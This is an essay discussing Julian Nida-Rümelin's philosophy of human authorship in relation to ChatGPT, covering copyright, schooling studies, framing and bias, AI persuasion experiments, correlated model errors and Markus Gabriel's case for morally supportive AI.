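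Naming a source can also do harm. GEMA complained that ChatGPT had attributed altered lyrics to songwriters who never wrote them. The Munich court dismissed only this part of GEMA's case.

### What he means by authorship

For Nida-Rümelin, human authorship concerns how people lead their lives, not just who wrote a text. In the interview with bidt, he ties it to the German constitution, whose first 19 articles protect people's freedom to live by their own ideas as long as they don't hinder others. He adds that authorship needs political support, including advanced education and a welfare state.

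Nida-Rümelin explains decisions in the same terms. A person weighs reasons for and against doing something and ends the weighing by deciding. The decision expresses an intention, which the person later carries out. He holds that no ethical "meta-principle" can replace this weighing. Suppose a woman has promised to speak at a friend's wedding and her father falls ill that morning. On his account, she has to judge how much each reason counts rather than calculate the answer from a rule such as "always produce the most happiness", and she should look for the solution that restricts as few values as possible. She might stay with her father and ask someone else to read out her speech, and she would be responsible to both him and her friend for her choice.

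In the same interview, Klaus Staudacher used a spam filter to explain why machines do not decide. He does not object when people say that the filter "decided" an email was spam, if they mean it as a metaphor. But he says that people had already set the criteria when they programmed the filter and perhaps trained it. The result of a real decision is not known in advance, since otherwise there would be nothing left to decide.

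The spam filter example works well for a simple filter but less well for a chatbot, because nobody writes down the criteria by which a language model picks its words or knows its answer beforehand. But unpredictability can't be what makes something a decision, since a coin toss is unpredictable too. Nida-Rümelin's condition that a decision must conclude a weighing of reasons is better because it excludes the coin toss. A chatbot can list reasons on both sides and then recommend something, but whether it weighs them depends on whether it understands them, which the spam filter example doesn't settle.

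Staudacher's example is more useful as a guide to responsibility. If a filter hides a job offer, we should ask who built, trained and relied on the filter, because it makes no sense to blame the filter itself. The Munich court reasoned similarly. It held OpenAI liable for what ChatGPT wrote because OpenAI controlled the process, and added that control could pass to a user who deliberately provokes an infringing answer.

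### Who is the author of an article drafted by a chatbot?

Suppose a town councillor asks a chatbot for an 800-word article against closing the local swimming pool. She changes a few sentences and publishes the article under her own name.

Nida-Rümelin does not discuss such a case in his published remarks on ChatGPT, but his view implies a fairly clear answer. Publishing the article was her action, so she is responsible for it, including any false figure or plagiarised sentence in it. How far she is its author in his sense depends on what she did with the draft. If she checked the arguments and found them convincing, the article expresses her judgement even though she chose few of the words. If she barely read it, she is still responsible for it, but she has not weighed the reasons for what it says.

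Copyright depends on who created the text. German law protects only personal intellectual creations, so a chatbot can't be an author. The councillor may not be one either, because a short request leaves nearly all the wording to the software. Quite possibly nobody holds copyright in the draft, though she could acquire it in parts that she substantially rewrites. If the draft contains a memorised passage from someone else's work, that person keeps their rights in it.

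Ordinary speech is less settled, since many readers would call the article the councillor's and also say that she didn't write it, much as they do with a politician's speech. The novelist Nina George says in *Killt ChatGPT den Deutschaufsatz?* (Bajohr, George and Paterno, 2025) that people who write a book constantly reflect on what they have written, reach new insights by writing and take responsibility for the language. This is a reason not to call the councillor the author, since she has done only some of these things. Credit and blame may also differ. Her case fits well with a proposal by Porsdam Mann and colleagues, cited in *ChatGPT: deconstructing the debate and moving it forward* (Coeckelbergh and Gunkel, 2023), that people can be blamed for what they produce with AI, while it is less obvious that they deserve credit.

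### The objection that authorship is a questionable idea

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel think the debate takes authorship too much for granted. They argue that both admirers and critics of ChatGPT imagine authors in full control of language and technology, but that no writer has ever had such control. Language shapes what people can think, and tools change how they write. Someone who works with a chatbot, for example, may stop thinking through the sentences and think about prompts instead. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel therefore propose to treat people, language and technology as co-authors.

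They then question whether texts need authors at all. They draw on Michel Foucault, who held that texts acquired authors only in the modern era, because people wanted someone to hold responsible, and that the role of author may disappear. They also cite Roland Barthes, who held that a text's meaning depends on its readers, not on the writer's intentions. On this view, a chatbot's text can be meaningful even if nobody meant anything by it.

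Nida-Rümelin does not appear to have answered them, so this reply is reconstructed from his view. He could grant that nobody fully controls language and that readers help to make meaning. His idea of authorship requires only that a person can respond to reasons and answer for what they do. The councillor did not invent English or the arguments for public swimming pools, but her neighbours can ask her why she published the article, and she can defend it or withdraw it. If the chatbot is her co-author, it is unclear what share of the responsibility it could carry. Foucault's history even supports this reply, because people still want to hold someone responsible. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel want that too, since they call for people to develop and use chatbots responsibly.

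The reply succeeds against the proposal to abolish authors, but it doesn't answer the point about prompts. If the councillor takes her reasons as well as her sentences from the chatbot, she may answer her neighbours fluently with arguments she has never weighed. Nida-Rümelin could treat this as a danger to authorship rather than proof that authorship is an illusion. In his 2024 essay, he asks how people can ensure that digital technology strengthens rather than weakens human authorship, which assumes that it could do either.

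## Education, public debate and moral judgement

Chatbots may strengthen or weaken human authorship, depending partly on whether their users can still judge for themselves. Nida-Rümelin expects schools to teach people this independent judgement.

### What schools should teach

Nida-Rümelin's fullest account of education, the chapter *Digital Education* (Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld, 2022), is older than ChatGPT. In it, he and Weidenfeld discuss *The Lawnmower Man*, a 1992 film in which a researcher loads disk after disk of information into the brain of a gardener's assistant, who learns very fast and becomes a tyrant. They use the film to illustrate schooling that piles up information and leaves no time to think about it. They write that knowledge consists of justified and true beliefs, so data become knowledge only when someone assesses and interprets them.

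They argue that schools should still teach a canon, a shared body of knowledge, even though anyone can look up facts, because people who know nothing about a subject can't tell what still needs clarifying or disagree about it sensibly. They grant that any choice of canon is partly arbitrary, and they take seriously the objection that it devalues whatever it leaves out. They would leave out practice with digital products because the products change too fast. The same argument would count against school courses in writing prompts for chatbots.

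Nida-Rümelin has said little in detail about schools since ChatGPT appeared. In their WELT article, he and Dorothea Winter accept chatbots in teaching and training and, in bidt's translation, "as a representation of discourse situations and bodies of knowledge". A teacher could apply this by having a class ask a chatbot for the best arguments on each side of a dispute and then criticise them. He does not appear to have published any proposal on essays or examinations. London Speaker Bureau asked him in 2024 how education should adapt and what knowledge people will need, but its public page gives only the questions.

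The German Ethics Council held an online forum on ChatGPT in schools on 13 December 2023, when Nida-Rümelin was the council's vice chair. The programme, *KI im Klassenzimmer* (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2023), does not list him as a speaker or moderator. One of the three speakers, Judith Simon, said in language close to his that people should delegate tasks to AI only in ways that extend human agency and authorship.

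Another speaker, Doris Weßels, contradicted his charge of plagiarism. She had a model continue the words "Angela Merkel flew to". The first attempt gave China and the second Jerusalem, although Washington was more probable than Jerusalem. She concluded that such models produce unique texts rather than plagiarism, a distinction she called very important for education. She overstated this, since models do reproduce some memorised passages, but she was right that the distinction matters in practice, because a teacher who suspects that a chatbot wrote an essay will usually not find an original.

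In *Vox Populi, Vox ChatGPT*, Zuber and Gogoll (2023), two researchers at bidt, use Nida-Rümelin's philosophy to explain why pupils should not leave their thinking to chatbots. They start from Kant's account of judgement, the ability to see which rule a particular case falls under. A pupil may know that plagiarism is wrong and still not know whether handing in a chatbot's outline counts as plagiarism. She could turn to a second rule, but she would then have to judge whether that rule fits her case, and so on without end. Kant inferred that judgement is a talent that people develop by practice and cannot learn from rules. If Kant is right, pupils who let a chatbot judge for them miss that practice. Zuber and Gogoll therefore want schools to train children to form coherent thoughts of their own and to tell a model's output from genuine reasoning.

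### Experiments on learning with chatbots

Experiments give this worry some support, at least in mathematics. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a study of nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. After a teacher had reviewed a topic, some classes practised with their books and notes, some with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and some with a tutoring version of it. The researchers gave the tutoring version the correct solutions and told it to offer hints instead of answers. All the pupils then took an exam without help.

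During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those with only books and notes, and pupils with the tutoring version scored 127% higher. In the exam, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Those who had used the tutoring version did about as well as the pupils without AI, so their higher practice scores did not mean that they had learned more. The ordinary chatbot also got only about half the problems right, and a pupil still learning a method would find its mistakes hard to spot. This fits Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld's argument that people need their own knowledge to check what they find.

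A study at Harvard had a much better result. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, followed 194 physics students through two lessons. Half the students took the first lesson at home with an AI tutor and the second in class, and the other half did the reverse. The classes were good ones, with students working on problems in groups. Students still learned more than twice as much with the tutor, measured by the median gain between tests before and after the lesson, and they typically spent 49 minutes instead of 60. The instructors had written the tutor's solutions in advance and set it to take students through them one step at a time. The tests did not measure how much the students remembered months later.

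The two studies are compatible, because the harm came from a chatbot that simply gave answers. They support Nida-Rümelin's view that digital tools help in the classroom if people use them competently, and they would not support a ban. But both tested exercises with a correct solution. Neither measured his main concern, whether young people learn to weigh reasons on questions where nobody can look up the answer, such as whether 16-year-olds should vote.

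### One answer, and bias from the data

The WELT article makes two complaints about what chatbots do to public debate. The first concerns the framing effect, in which what a presentation stresses or leaves out influences the reader's judgement. Suppose someone asks why the western Roman Empire fell, and the answer dwells on invasions, mentions taxes briefly and omits epidemics. Every sentence may be true, but the reader still gets a lopsided picture. According to bidt's summary, Nida-Rümelin and Winter think ChatGPT makes this worse because "This answer stands alone – without alternatives, without relations, without classification". They say that even people who grew up with the internet get the impression that the answer is the only relevant result.

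In the 2018 book, Nida-Rümelin had almost the opposite worry. He and Weidenfeld wrote that the web confronts people with a far greater variety of theories and ideologies than before, without the librarians, editors and reviewers who used to sort them. A chatbot does some of that sorting again, but nobody takes responsibility for the selection as an editor does. Nida-Rümelin concludes from both worries that people need more judgement of their own.

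The complaint is too strong as a description of how chatbots answer. A user can ask for other explanations, and a chatbot often lists several without being asked. bidt's summary also cites no evidence about what users actually believe after reading an answer. The danger is most plausible for people who know too little about a subject to notice that something is missing.

The second complaint is bias, which Nida-Rümelin and Winter understand as a discriminatory distortion of perception, memory or opinion. They trace it to a biased selection of data or to errors in processing them. If a language model's training text mostly calls nurses "she" and surgeons "he", training makes those pronouns more probable, and the model's stories will tend to repeat the pattern even if nobody intends it.

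Their remedy is more transparency about the data. The EU's AI Act moved in this direction in August 2025, when it began to require companies that release new general-purpose models to publish a summary of the models' training content. Such a summary can show outsiders that a model was trained on little Turkish or Polish text, but not why it gave a particular answer. It also misses bias that enters after the first stage of training, when human graders reward some answers over others, so a company would also have to publish its grading instructions.

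### How far chatbots change people's minds

Framing and bias can slant a chatbot's answers without anyone intending it, but someone can also set up a chatbot to persuade. The WELT article does not measure this danger. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) report that AI was more persuasive than debate champions. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations, so it affected what people did as well as what they said they believed.

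In an experiment with 3,160 people, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*) found that covert persuasion had much less effect than open persuasion. For eight weeks, a chatbot argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without telling them it was trying to persuade them. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

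Of the two conditions, the covert one is closer to what Nida-Rümelin and Winter fear, since chatbot users aren't told when an answer is slanted. The result suggests that occasional slant has little effect on people who already hold a view. It is weaker evidence about subjects on which people have no view yet, where a first answer may have more influence. A shift of one point could still decide a close vote if very many voters used the same chatbot.

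The 21 points are harder to interpret from Nida-Rümelin's standpoint, because the size of a shift in opinion doesn't show what caused it. He wants people to respond to reasons, as someone does when a better argument changes their mind. If the chatbot persuaded people with true and relevant reasons, he would have little to object to in the change itself. If it used invented statistics or flattery, the same shift would be a loss of authorship.

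### Playing models against each other

In the Bayern 2 podcast, which bidt summarises, Nida-Rümelin advised playing models against each other for a hint of what is right. This partly addresses his complaint about chatbots giving a single answer, because a second chatbot may frame the subject differently. The hint is less reliable if the models make the same mistakes.

Suppose models A and B each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. The probability that both are wrong is

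P(A wrong and B wrong) = P(A wrong) × P(B wrong, given that A is wrong)

If A's and B's errors are independent, B is wrong 10% of the time whether or not A is, so both are wrong 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If B is wrong on half the questions that A gets wrong, both are wrong 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of the time.

This makes a large difference to someone who checks one model's answers against the other's. Out of 100 questions, models with independent errors would on average agree on 82 and both be wrong on 1 of these, so an answer they shared would be wrong about 1.2% of the time. Models with overlapping errors would agree on 90 and both be wrong on 5, or about 5.6%. Disagreement would reveal nine of A's ten mistakes if the errors were independent, but only five if they overlapped.

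Real models' errors overlap a good deal. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. In one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Developers train on much of the same text, which could explain the overlap without one model copying another.

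Nida-Rümelin's advice to compare chatbots' answers is sound if users treat disagreement as a warning but don't treat agreement as proof. He called the result a hint. If two chatbots disagree about a medicine's side effects, at least one is wrong or incomplete, and the user can read the leaflet or ask a pharmacist. Two chatbots that agree may both be repeating the same popular mistake. Comparing answers is least effective against bias from the training data, because if both models' data has the same slant, their answers are likely to have it too.

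### Whether ChatGPT needs a moral compass

Nida-Rümelin and Winter also write that ChatGPT lacks "a moral compass". Nida-Rümelin made a similar point for the Ethics Council in March 2023, when he said in the press release for its report on humans and machines that AI applications cannot replace human intelligence, responsibility and evaluation.

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld's 2018 book helps to explain the phrase. They write that the gardener's assistant in the film has lost his moral compass. He has vast amounts of information but no empathy, no mature personality and no sense of how to find his way among other people. If a moral compass is part of a mature personality, ChatGPT lacks one because it isn't a person, and better answers could not show that it has one.

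Many readers will take the claim to mean that ChatGPT gives poor moral advice, which is much more doubtful. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of a philosopher who writes The New York Times's ethics column. Americans rated the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful. The ratings reflect what people find convincing rather than what is right, but they make it hard to dismiss the advice as obviously worthless.

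Kant's argument about rules counts against a machine that applies a list of ethical rules, since no list contains the judgement needed to apply it. It doesn't settle whether language models can judge, because developers train them on examples, which is closer to the practice that Kant thought judgement requires. Zuber and Gogoll deny that models judge for a different reason. They argue that models do not share human life and feelings and so do not understand the person they are talking to. Their argument therefore depends on whether models understand anything.

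The philosopher Markus Gabriel (2026) thinks AI can and should make people morally better. In an excerpt from his book *Ethische Intelligenz*, which the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung printed in January, he argues that people use language to express feelings as well as to describe things. A couple arguing about who takes out the rubbish are also arguing about how each of them feels. The text that people feed to AI systems therefore contains patterns of their inner lives that the systems can detect, including some that people are unaware of themselves. In his view, ethics begins when people learn to express their feelings, because only then can they decide which impulses to follow and which to restrain. He concludes that an AI system that helps them do this can improve them morally.

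In the extract, he compares philosophers' attempts to set limits that AI will never cross to desperate incantations, but he does not mention Nida-Rümelin. He also rejects the description of language models as autocomplete on steroids, which he attributes to the philosopher Ned Block.

The first half of his argument is plausible, and people already ask chatbots for advice about their relationships. But he offers little evidence for his boldest claim, that AI systems "know" us better than all psychotherapists, pastors and social scientists combined. The last step also has a gap, because insight into someone's feelings helps a manipulator as much as a good adviser and does not by itself make anyone better.

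He and Nida-Rümelin disagree less on the main point than it seems. For example, a man who is furious with his sister about the care of their mother might describe the quarrel to a chatbot, which points out that he has mentioned three times how rarely he visits. He realises that he feels guilty, and he rings his sister to apologise. The chatbot can help in this way without a moral compass, as a diary can. Because the man has weighed the reasons himself, Nida-Rümelin could welcome the result as technology strengthening authorship. He would object if the man asked the chatbot what to do and did what it said.

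It is less clear whether Gabriel would object too. According to the headline of Bos's June 2026 newspaper report, *„Kant war ein Schwachkopf*, Gabriel wants to leave moral questions to AI, but the headline is not quoting him. phil.cologne's *Ethical Intelligence* (2026), written for a festival event that month, summarises his case and describes AI agents that understand people's values and support them morally, which leaves the decision with people. Nida-Rümelin would accept such support but deny that the agents understand anyone's values.

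Gabriel and Nida-Rümelin differ more sharply over method. Gabriel calls for an ethics "that can be translated into software" and wants companies to build and sell it. Nida-Rümelin holds that no single principle can replace the weighing of reasons, so he would expect any such software to leave out this essential part of moral judgement. Gabriel also observes that chatbots follow every answer with an offer to continue so that users don't turn away. This gives a further reason to doubt his proposal, since a company that profits from long conversations has little incentive to build a chatbot that tells users to stop typing and call someone close to them.
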